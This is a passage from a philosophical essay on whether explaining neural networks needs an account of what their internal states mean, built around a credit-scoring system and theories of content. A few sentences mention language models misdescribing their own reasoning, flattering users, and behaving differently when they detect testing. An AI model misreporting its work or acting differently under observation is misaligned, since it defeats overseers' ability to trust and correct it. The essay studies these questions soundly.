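The fourth premise shows that people can sometimes do without knowledge of internal mechanisms, which is a much weaker claim than that such knowledge is irrelevant. Similarly, fingerprints are evidence even though a court can convict a burglar without them.

The comparison with people also has a weak point, because a loan officer can tell Lucie why she was refused, and she can judge the answer by what she knows of people in general. SmartCredit gives her only a number. A language model can produce an explanation in words, but the explanation may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, and researchers found the mistake by studying its internal workings. In that case, internal evidence was relevant to whether an explanation in ordinary words was true.

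According to Friedman and Duede (2026), Cappelen and Dever later argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that results about internal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a language model's mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module", named after the linguist, that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never discover the module, although any explanation of how the brain functions would have to include it.

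The example shows that researchers who rely on one type of internal evidence can miss something important. This is less worrying for a trained network, because researchers who have all its weights have the whole model. A closer parallel would be a filter in the system around the model, which researchers could miss if they studied only the model. But the evidence they have is still relevant, even if they might have missed something.

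Cappelen and Dever concede that they give Lucie no procedure for obtaining SmartCredit's reasons. If their argument is sound, it shows what kind of answer she should want and where she won't find it. The bank's experiments on her record can show what lowered her score, but not SmartCredit's reasons in Cappelen and Dever's sense.

### The stop-sign detector

Alfred, the sceptical engineer in Cappelen and Dever's book, would reject the first premise along with the demand for meanings. On the view they call "No-Content-Just-Evidence", a network's output is useful in the way a hoofprint is useful to a hunter. The print is evidence that a deer passed, but it isn't a statement that one did. A bank can rely on a score of 550 as evidence of risk without assuming that the score means anything.

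Cappelen and Dever respond with the example of a network that detects stop signs in images. They ask what makes it a stop-sign detector, since its output is also evidence of red octagons, road junctions, and whatever pattern of pixels triggers it. If only correlation matters, the network seems to detect all of these equally.

The difficulty is clearer with adversarial images, which someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. Suppose an altered picture of a tree makes the network output "stop sign". The network has made a mistake if that output is supposed to indicate stop signs, but it has worked perfectly if the output is supposed to indicate the pixel pattern that always triggers it. Calling the output a mistake therefore requires a standard for what it was supposed to indicate.

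Alfred has a good reply. The people who built the network wanted to find stop signs, so they can call its output misleading when it doesn't help them do that. A prankster can also mislead the hunter by making a false print with carved hooves, and nobody needs to decide what the print means to call it misleading.

However, this reply relies on the purposes of designers and users to pick out one correlation from many. Those purposes are the sort of external facts that, on Cappelen and Dever's view, give an output its content. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to use the word "content". Alfred can also point out that the example concerns only the output. A standard for calling the output right or wrong doesn't assign any meaning to the neurons between the input and the output.

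Anyone can check for a stop sign by looking at the road, but Lucie's score is harder to check. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that a prediction can normally be checked against facts that exist independently of it, but when a bank uses a prediction to decide who gets a loan, its decision determines the facts. If the bank refuses Lucie, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid that mortgage. Browne and Swift think this makes an explanation especially necessary.

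### When one calculation explains and misleads

Browne and Swift also start from adversarial images when they claim that "there can be no explanation without semantics". By semantics they mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for.

They compare adversarial images with what-if explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 for decisions such as a refused loan. To find such an explanation, a program solves the following problem:

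minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

Here x is the original input, y′ is an output different from the one x received, and d measures how far the altered input x′ is from x. A program that looks for an adversarial image solves the same problem. Although a refused applicant learns something from the result, people shown an altered picture of a tree are more puzzled than before.

Browne and Swift consider two explanations of this difference that Wachter and colleagues offered. The first is that makers of adversarial images use unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. But other researchers made a network misclassify most images by altering a single pixel in each, and a change to one visible pixel is no more enlightening. The second is that adversarial images don't belong to the space of real images. However, networks still misclassify some adversarial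 images after they have been printed and photographed.

Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the altered numbers mean. For example, suppose the inputs to the one-neuron lending network can take any value from 0 to 1, and the bank approves anyone whose output max(0, a + b − 1) is at least 0.5. For an applicant with a = 1 and b = 0, the smallest change that gets approval is raising b to 0.5. If b is savings, this is useful advice. But if a and b are the brightness of two pixels, then by the same calculation, raising one pixel to half its maximum brightness would change the classification, but that doesn't give anyone a reason for it.

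The argument shows that a what-if explanation needs meaningful inputs to help an ordinary person. In the loan example, the bank knows what the inputs mean because its records are labelled, and the explanation doesn't mention the network's internal states. SmartCredit's inputs are labelled too, so the argument gives Lucie no grounds for demanding to know what the neuron with the output 13,483 means.

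Browne and Swift reach their stronger conclusion because deep networks typically work on raw data, such as pixels and characters. They think researchers must find meaning in the hidden layers of such networks or "concede defeat". They would say that a unit means "whiskers" to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers. They agree with Cappelen and Dever that explanations need content, but would look for it inside the network.

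Their slogan is too strong for explanations aimed at engineers. An engineer could trace how one altered pixel changed a network's activations, find the connections that magnified the change, and retrain the network to resist it. This would explain the failure even if none of the activations corresponded to a human concept.

### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

Chalmers also thinks that content matters, and he makes a concrete proposal for finding it, called propositional interpretability. It would explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which is how people usually explain one another's actions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

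A list of the concepts active in a model is not enough to establish what its states mean. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the complete proposition does not settle the model's attitude towards it. A model that represents a certain group of people as often being refused loans might believe that this happens, or have it as a goal. The difference matters to anyone worried about safety or discrimination.

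Chalmers's central challenge to researchers is to build a thought-logging system, which would take the facts about an AI system's computation and any relevant facts about its environment, and list the AI's propositional attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The logging system could be extended with reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it, and mechanism logging, which would record the internal mechanisms responsible.

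A reason log for SmartCredit is close to what Lucie asked for. It might show a judgement that she had paid late three times, linked to a judgement that she was a poor risk. A mechanism log would then help the engineer test whether the link was real.

No such system exists, and Chalmers describes several obstacles. A complete log might be infinite, because anyone who believes one claim arguably also believes, for every other claim, that at least one of the two is true. Theories of what determines a state's content are incomplete. Sparse autoencoders can supply an open-ended list of items, but mostly at the level of concepts, and some items may not even be concepts. One item found in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters its user, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

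Another worry is that a credit-scoring network has no beliefs, because it has no mind. Chalmers replies that researchers can define broader states, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes, that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. This avoids the argument about minds, but if a thermostat's goal counts as an attitude, then finding that SmartCredit has attitudes doesn't show that it weighed Lucie's case as an assessor would.

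### If content depends on the surroundings

Externalism poses a problem for thought logging because researchers who examine only a model's computation would miss some of what determines the contents of its thoughts. Chalmers offers three possible responses. The log could take facts about the environment as an input. It could record only narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Or it could rely on environmental facts where they are available and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

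The inner neuron of the two-neuron network g must have the same narrow content in a bank as in a fire alarm, because the network is the same in both. At best, that content is something like "whatever the second input measures is low". That could be enough for an engineer who wants to know how the network combines its inputs, but an applicant who wants to hear about her savings also needs the bank's description of its data.

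Large networks with rich connections between their states might have much more specific narrow contents than g does. Chalmers thinks narrow content may serve many of the purposes of interpretability. He doesn't need it to serve all of them, because facts about the environment are often easy to obtain, as when the bank knows which column of its data contains savings.

### Whether the algorithm and its causes are enough

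Many people who study networks would say that once they know the algorithm and what causes what, nothing is left to explain. A one-sentence rule accounts for every output of g and the effect of every intervention on it. Calling one of the inputs "savings" helps the reader but doesn't affect the calculation.

Chalmers accepts that such an explanation may be possible in principle for any AI system. He thinks it would have three weaknesses:

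- People might find it very hard to understand.
- It would predict what the system does without saying why the system did it.
- It would miss generalisations.

Explanations that say what a network's states mean can also be hard to understand. An account of a large model's beliefs could be too long for anyone to read, while an algorithm described at the right level of detail can fit in one sentence. Causal abstraction is meant to provide such simplifications.

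A defender of algorithms will answer the second weakness by saying that the late payments are why the score fell. Chalmers is asking for the system's reasons, and part of the dispute is whether SmartCredit has any. The objection is more persuasive for a system that plans. Someone who asks why a chess program gave up its queen wants to hear that this forces checkmate in three moves, and a list of the operations that selected the move would not answer the question.

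The hardest objection to answer is that purely algorithmic explanations lose generalisations. Two chess programs may use entirely different algorithms and still both protect a king under attack. Saying that they "want to win and can see the threat" explains the behaviour of both programs and of human players, and predicts what each will do in untried positions. Two separate algorithmic accounts would treat the resemblance as a coincidence. A defender of algorithms can reply that both programs search for moves that lead to a higher score, which states the common pattern without mentioning beliefs or desires. But the defender then has to say what the score is for, and "winning at chess" already describes the programs' goal.

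Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist, and grants that algorithmic explanations will often predict behaviour better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. The disagreement is therefore only about whether explanations that leave out what a system's states mean are enough for every purpose, and the chess programs suggest that they aren't.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan keeps talk of content but denies that content is part of the mechanism. *How to think about mental content* (2014) distinguishes two kinds. Mathematical content is the function that a part of the system computes. Cognitive content is what we would ordinarily say the part is about, such as an edge, a face or a late payment. For Egan, only mathematical content belongs to the scientific theory, and cognitive content is a "gloss" that "serves a heuristic purpose" (quoted in Matthen's *Representationalism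 Defended*).

For g, the theory proper would specify the inner neuron's function, max(0, 1 − b), and how the rest of the network uses the result. These are the same in the bank and in the fire alarm. The theory would also include facts about the system's surroundings, which Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* calls its ecological component. In the bank, one such fact is that b comes from savings records. Together, these facts explain why the network succeeds in picking out the applicants the bank wants, without the added claim that the neuron represents low savings.

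Egan argues in *Reply to Matthen* that a theory which departs from common sense must at some point return to it and show that it has answered the questions people started with. The gloss is still needed for this. Lucie asked about her payments and her income, and the bank has to answer in those terms. Egan's view therefore implies that the bank's letter can be a good translation of the real explanation without being part of it, but not that the letter may leave content out.

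Critics think the content is less optional than that. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that a well-known 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao distinguishes the system's states by their contents, and that the system's own ability to discriminate and decode limits what those contents can be. On this view, scientists discover the contents and don't choose them for convenience. Matthen welcomes Egan's attention to mathematical content, but argues that its relation to cognitive content helps us understand how a perceiver relates to its environment.

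Egan can reply that finding a reliable code in a system's states doesn't show which property the code represents, since several properties may occur together. But the evidence still rules out many glosses. For example, a bank couldn't call an activation "late payments" if the activation stayed the same whether or not people paid late.

A different objection is that mathematical content may be no more secure than cognitive content. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, considers a component that one can interpret as computing either AND or OR. Suppose a component takes two signals, each low, middle or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The function it computes depends on which signals count as 1:

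| Inputs | Output | If only "high" counts as 1 | If "middle" and "high" count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

The physical causes are the same under both readings. Shagrir argues that the OR reading can explain what a system does in one situation, but only the AND reading can explain what it does in another. If the theory gives no basis for choosing between them, mathematical content would be a gloss too, leaving only the causes.

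A natural reply is that the rest of the system determines which reading is right. If the bank's software approves loans only when this component's output is high, the right reading is AND. Facts outside the component then fix its mathematical content, much as externalists say that facts outside a system fix what it is about. Egan could accept this and still hold that "AND" explains more than "savings". The boundary between theory and gloss would then depend on how useful each description is, which is a weaker claim than that only one of them is real.

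### Treating the network as if it had beliefs

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that mention beliefs and desires, whether or not anything inside the network matches them. The defence rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can work out its likely moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett thinks that if this works, there is no further question about whether the computer really has those beliefs.

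Zerilli is concerned only with explanations that let people judge whether a decision was justified. For that purpose, an explanation is often good enough if it is short enough to understand and predicts the system's outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that mattered to most of its members, not what happened in the members' brains. A network that makes decisions in place of a person should normally meet the same standard as the person.

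Zerilli describes a network with 80 inputs and three hidden layers that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose its learned "beliefs" included the rule that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness is high-risk, along with similar rules about past offences and good behaviour. An observer could then predict that the network would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. If the rules also linked a prisoner's ethnic background to crime, that would be enough to challenge the decision, whatever was happening in the hidden layers.

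For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, lets us predict further mistakes, and makes it obvious that the classification was unjustified.

An explanation can be short and predictive but still name the wrong factor. Zerilli describes a model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores well while misdescribing how the model reached them. Zerilli admits that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable because it would reveal a pattern that matters. A prisoner who relied on it in court could still lose, because the authority could truthfully say that race was not an input. The Court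 of Justice of the EU also requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

Zerilli's own standard can deal with much of this problem if testers choose unusual inputs. If they change only a prisoner's criminal history, an explanation based on race will wrongly predict no change in the score. The standard can't distinguish two networks that agree on every input, such as f and g. That may not matter to a person judging a decision, since the applicant refused for low savings has the same grounds for complaint whichever network the bank uses.

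A belief attributed to a network can also apply to very few of its decisions. Zerilli notes that a rule that explains one decision may contradict a rule that holds for the network in general. In that case, "the network believes that snow indicates a wolf" explains a single output but sounds like an explanation of the whole model, and a reader might wrongly apply it to other outputs.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more about the mechanism, such as engineers who want to repair or improve a network, or people who can't tell what to make of a reason. A medical model once treated asthma as a sign that patients would recover from pneumonia, when patients with asthma did better because doctors treated them more aggressively. No statement of the model's belief would have revealed that cause, and people needed to know how hospitals treat asthma.

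The view also assumes that networks of this sort have no hidden motives, so the goals attributed to them can be taken at face value. This is reasonable for a credit-scoring network, but less so for a language model that can give misleading reports about itself or act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Behaviour across contexts first

Friedman and Duede also give priority to behaviour, but they write about language models and want much more varied evidence. They criticise researchers who look, often with probes, for an internal state that meets a list of conditions for belief and then conclude that the model has beliefs, because the same state might also meet the conditions for mere acceptance. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's story for a trial without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, one has to see whether the lawyer still relies on the story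 when the evidence or the stakes change.

They take their method from an argument in neuroscience that the study of behaviour has to guide the study of circuits. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had tested these fish with signals that covered the whole body, and had mapped how the fish avoid jamming one another. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals resembled communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

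For a language model, Friedman and Duede regard the conversation as the environment. Researchers can vary it in at least four ways:

- the training or standing instructions
- the type of prompt
- the tools available to the model
- how much of the earlier conversation it can use

They ask for severe tests, meaning tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

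One example Friedman and Duede give is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them make a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the subject, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. Afterwards, many of their stated views had changed, and their choices had changed to match. Such changes matter to anyone who relies on a model through a long conversation. Friedman and Duede point out that the result holds whether or not the models have beliefs.

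They also cite research that found models' false statements tend to be more story-like than their true ones. A user could therefore treat an unusually story-like answer as a warning that it may be false, without knowing how the model represents truth.

The best objection is that a model can behave the same way for different reasons. No set of conversations covers every situation, and a model that behaves well in tests may do so because it recognises that it is being tested. A difference inside the model might reveal this before its behaviour does. Friedman and Duede raise the problem of strategic behaviour themselves, and they still support studying mechanisms. They think behaviour should supply the hypotheses, which internal methods can then help to test. They also accept that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. This makes progress slow, which they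 consider a merit given the risks.

This reply makes their position more defensible but less distinctive, since researchers who trace circuits already start from something the model does, such as completing a rhyme. The two sides differ mainly in what they prioritise. Varied tests of a bank chatbot's behaviour are more useful than an unfinished map of its internal states for deciding how far to trust it next week, but the map might be more useful for finding out why it failed one of those tests.

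### Which questions need content

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "why did the network do that?" as one question. Lucie, the engineer and the safety researcher could use those words to ask different things, and what they have to know about content varies accordingly:

| Question | What one has to know about content |
|---|---|
| How much did this neuron's activation change the score? | Nothing |
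| How do the layers combine their inputs? | Nothing beyond the mathematical function, though a reader may want labels |
| Would Lucie have scored higher without the late payments? | What the input entries record |
| Is 550 a mistake? | What the score is supposed to indicate |
| What did SmartCredit take her late payments to show? | What its states mean, or which beliefs predict its behaviour |
| Is a harmful outcome something the model expects or something it is aiming at? | A proposition and the model's attitude to it |

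The bank can answer the question about late payments from the labels on its own data. It can say what 550 is supposed to indicate by describing how people trained SmartCredit and how they use it. Neither answer requires interpreting the hidden layers.

Only the last two rows require content that belongs to the model itself. For these, Zerilli would accept attributed beliefs that predict what the model does, while Chalmers would want those beliefs to follow from the computational facts, together with the model's surroundings where they matter. The choice makes a practical difference when two sets of beliefs predict the same behaviour in every test so far but would lead to different behaviour in an untested situation. A safety researcher can't wait for that situation to arise, so they have more reason than Lucie to want to know what would make one of the two attributions true.

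## Theories of what makes an internal state mean something

A safety researcher who asks whether a model expects a harmful outcome or aims at it needs to know what would make either answer true. Chalmers compares this with language, where knowing that "+" means addition is different from knowing what makes it mean that, such as the way people use the sign. A theory of content explains what makes something mean what it does. Philosophers have developed several such theories for minds, and researchers can try applying each one to a single unit in a network.

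Suppose an engineer studies N, a neuron in SmartCredit that lowers the score whenever it is active. In the records of 1,000 applicants, N is active for all 200 who have paid late. It is also active for 50 who always paid on time, because they recently changed banks and the change left a gap in their payment records. The engineer labels N "late payments". If that label is right, N misclassifies those 50 people, but if N means "late payments or a gap in the record", it classifies all 1,000 applicants correctly.

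### Correlation and cause

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. N carries information about late payments because 80% of the applicants who activate it have paid late, compared with 20% of all applicants. Researchers rely on the same idea when they label a unit according to the inputs that activate it.

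As with the stop-sign detector, though, correlation doesn't single out one content. N correlates better with "late payments or a gap in the record" than with late payments alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows how easily a state can carry information. It proves that, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations, the activations of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. Processing the sentence can't add information about the property, and the assumption ensures that none is lost. If carrying information were enough for representing it, BERT's activations would represent everything anyone could work out from the sentence.

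Informational theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry only true information, so N can't carry the information that a customer paid late if the customer paid on time. If representing something just meant carrying information in this sense, no state could represent anything falsely. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that looser notions of information, which allow for error, would avoid this problem.

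Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) sets out two objections by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. First, causes form chains. A missed payment leads to a report from the card company, then to an entry in the bank's data, and then to N's activation. Nothing in the chain itself determines which link N represents. Second, a change of bank also causes N to activate. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory seems to imply that N means "late payment or change of bank". A defender can reply that changing banks isn't a normal cause, but has to explain why without assuming that N is supposed to indicate late payments.

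### What training selected the unit to do

Teleosemantic theories get the missing standard from history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. In Ruth Millikan's classic version, a state's content depends on this kind of function.

Training adjusted N's connections to bring SmartCredit's scores closer to the human assessors' scores. Suppose the assessors marked people down for paying late but not for changing banks. N's response to late payments improved the scores, while its response to gaps made them worse. Training kept N because of its response to late payments, so on this theory N means "late payments" and misrepresents the 50 applicants.

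A state's history doesn't always settle what it means. Cells in a frog's brain respond to moving dark spots and help it catch prey, but philosophers still debate what the cells represent. In a pond, small dark moving things are usually food, and evolution favoured frogs that caught them, so the cells might mean "food", "fly" or just "small dark thing moving".

Donald Davidson's Swampman poses a different problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate behaves just as the original would, but it has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory its internal states mean nothing. Similarly, a program that chose weights at random could, by an enormous coincidence, produce an exact copy of SmartCredit. The copy would give every applicant the same score as SmartCredit would, but its N would have no function and so no content.

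Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled contents, but thinks it would acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. In his theory, learning and design can create the relevant functions, so a network doesn't need to have evolved. The random copy of SmartCredit is still a difficult case if nobody trains it further. The bank might keep it because its scores were useful, which is a kind of selection, but of the whole model and not of N in particular.

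### Inference and interpretation

According to conceptual-role theories, a state's content depends on how the state interacts with other states. N might mean "late payments" because entries about missed due dates activate it and it lowers the score. Chalmers observes that informational theories handle abstract concepts, such as addition or democracy, less well than theories based on how a system uses a state.

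Role-based theories of meaning have difficulty when the same role occurs in different settings. For example, the inner neuron of the two-neuron network g plays the same role in a bank as in a fire alarm. Some philosophers add a causal theory to settle what the state refers to. Others extend the role beyond the network to include the people who fill in the bank's records. But both approaches again raise the question of which outside cause matters.

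Interpretivists hold that a system's states have the contents that make the best overall sense of what the whole system does. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man, Karl, and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Chalmers's thought-logging system would do the same for a network. On this view, N would mean "late payments" if it had that meaning in the interpretation that made the most sense of SmartCredit.

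However, several accounts may make equally good sense. SmartCredit's scores might fit the belief that people who pay late are careless just as well as the belief that they are short of money. Cappelen and Dever add that this method may work only on systems that have beliefs, desires or rational action, and AI systems may have none of these.

Chalmers reports that few philosophers now think either information or use is enough by itself to give an internal state its meaning. His own theory relies mainly on something like information for perception and on inferential role for thought. N's content could then depend partly on what activates it and partly on how it affects the score.

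### Harding's three conditions

Researchers can make some progress without choosing between these theories. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes experiments to test for the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted and many philosophers accept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations, h, represent a property Z, such as whether an applicant has paid late.

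The first condition is that h carries information about Z. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Researchers can't usually calculate H(Z | h) exactly, but they can train a probe to predict Z from h. The probe's expected loss, a measure of its errors, is never lower than H(Z | h), so h carries at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. If half the applicants have paid late, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that h carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether an applicant has paid late.

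The second condition is that the network uses this information. A probe can't show this because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may not depend on information that the probe can find. Harding's test is to remove the information, leave everything else in place, and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read h, Harding uses many probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it. An alteration t removes information about Z if it makes every successful and plausible probe g less certain:

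H(g(t(h))) > H(g(h)).

It leaves everything else in place if, for every other property Y, the answers of the probes for Y barely change:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(t(h))) ≈ 0.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another.

The model's performance must also worsen in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead chose "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it might perform worse, but the alteration would have disturbed something other than number.

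The third condition is that h can misrepresent Z. Harding gives the example of BERT wrongly judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by altering h until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence. Conversely, swapping in a wrong value should cause a predictable error.

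Nobody can try every probe or check every other property, so the evidence from these experiments varies in strength but is never conclusive. Swapping in activations from another input avoids some of this work but assumes that the network represented that input correctly.

Some philosophers question the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content must pass, rather than as something that helps give a state its content.

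Harding doesn't present the conditions as a complete theory, because they say little about which of several possible contents a state has.

### What engineers and philosophers mean by "representation"

An engineer may call any activation inside a network a representation, in which case asking whether N represents anything makes little sense. In *Use and usability*, a team of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists compares the main uses of the word. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort them into three levels:

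| Level | What makes a state a representation | What it would take for N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It carries information | N correlates with late payments |
| 2 | The information is relevant to the system's goals, or is in a format that the system could use | A simple probe can read late payments from N, and they matter to the score |
| 3 | The system actually uses it | Changing N changes the score as one would expect if N represented late payments |

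Baker and colleagues don't consider the higher levels more correct. At level 1, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This sounds odd but causes no problems in a study of how much information a signal contains. Level 2 explains why it makes sense to say that the brain works out what an object is. The signals leaving the eye already contain the information needed to identify the object, but in a form that is hard to use. Later processing makes it accessible. Harding's second condition belongs at level 3.

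A state can misrepresent something only at the higher levels. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. If a brain area responded in the same way to faces and to such sockets, then at level 1 it would represent "face or face-like socket" and would never be wrong. Its response to a socket is a mistake only if its task is to recognise people. Even level 3 doesn't settle what a state means. Experiments have shown that the frog uses the cells that respond to dark spots, but the debate about what those cells represent continues.

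The different uses of the word can lead to bad inferences. Landau and Keren discuss the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues had found that as models improve, their activations become more alike, in that two inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in another. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

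Landau and Keren accept the engineering use of "representation" but argue that similar arrangements of activations don't show what the activations are about. The models may only be developing similar useful structures. Similarity is also more likely to arise by chance in larger models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

The word may be worth keeping despite its ambiguity. In a paper summarised on The Brains Blog, the philosophers Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa regard the ambiguity of a similar term, "neuronal representation", as a sign of science in progress. But when an engineer tells a customer that a layer "represents late payments", the customer should ask whether someone has found information about late payments in the layer or shown that the model uses it.

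### One neuron with several possible meanings

The one-neuron lending network, f = max(0, a + b − 1), shows how much can remain open even when every fact about a network is known. Suppose half the applicants in its training data had both a high income and high savings, and the other half had neither. The network's single neuron could mean any of the following:

| Income (a) | Savings (b) | Output | "High income" | "High savings" | "Both high" | "At least one high" |
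|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | True | False | False | True |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | False | True | False | True |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | True | True | True | True |

Only the first and last rows occurred in training, and in those rows all four descriptions are true of exactly the same people. The output therefore carries one bit of information about each description. Harding's test for use can't distinguish the descriptions on this data either, because an alteration can't remove information about income while preserving information about savings. Harding allows that in such cases there may be no fact about which property a state represents.

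The training history doesn't help. A network that copied only a, or only b, would also have made no mistakes on this data, so the training data did not favour "both high" over the alternatives.

The engineer can learn more by testing an applicant with a = 1 and b = 0, a combination that never occurred in training. The output is 0, so neither a high income nor having at least one of the two is enough to activate the neuron. That leaves "high savings" and "both high". Setting a = 0 and b = 1 also gives 0, which rules out "high savings".

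These tests show only what activates the neuron. It could still mean "high income" and be wrong whenever savings are low. That reading is strained, since the neuron responds to the two inputs in exactly the same way, but only a theory of content can rule it out.

The tests also don't settle whether the neuron means "creditworthy". An applicant is creditworthy if they would repay the loan, and some people with low savings would. The output for such a person is 0, which is a mistake if the neuron means "creditworthy" but correct if it means "both high". The engineer has already tried all four possible inputs, so further experiments on the network can't show which meaning is right.

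The theories imply different answers here. An informational theory supports "both high", because the output matches that perfectly and creditworthiness only roughly. On a teleosemantic theory, the answer depends on where the training labels came from. If they came from records of who repaid, the neuron's function is plausibly to track creditworthiness. If they came from human assessors, its function may be to pick out people whom an assessor would approve. A conceptual-role theorist might favour "creditworthy" because the neuron's activation leads to approval, and an interpretivist might favour it because it explains why a bank would want such a network.

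The choice affects how the bank describes its errors. Suppose the bank refuses a reliable customer who has low savings. If the neuron means "creditworthy", it misrepresented the customer. If the neuron means "both high", it represented the customer's finances correctly, and the fault lies in the bank's decision to lend only when both are high.

### Networks trained only on text

SmartCredit's inputs record facts about people, but a language model's training data may consist entirely of text, which makes it less obvious how its activations could be about rain or dogs. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older AI programs. In his example, someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each word defined only by more Chinese words.

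In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether language models can escape the grounding problem, since they process lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols. They argue that the relevant connection is between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to, rather than links to the senses, other words or a community of speakers. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they give two conditions for this connection. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

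They think text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing carry information about the weather. Humans also depend on indirect connections like this, since most people know about quarks and ancient cities only from what others have told or shown them.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If this training rewards true answers, it preserves internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model learning to predict legal moves in a board game can do better if its activations track the pieces on the board.

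On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. A model trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training selected for representing more than that.

One reader replied that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they claim only that some states have content, not that the model understands anything. Another reader raised the more troublesome objection that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, such as one that keeps a furnace at a steady temperature, to behave successfully. If a controller's states also have content, finding content in a language model is less remarkable than it first appears.

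It is also unclear what fine-tuning selects for. If people rate the answers, training may preserve states that track what people believe rather than what is true. The same doubt applies to SmartCredit, which learned from assessors' scores. The case that a model's states are about the world is stronger when training checks answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program the model wrote.

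The abstract of a talk at a 2026 philosophy conference, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), sets out three options:

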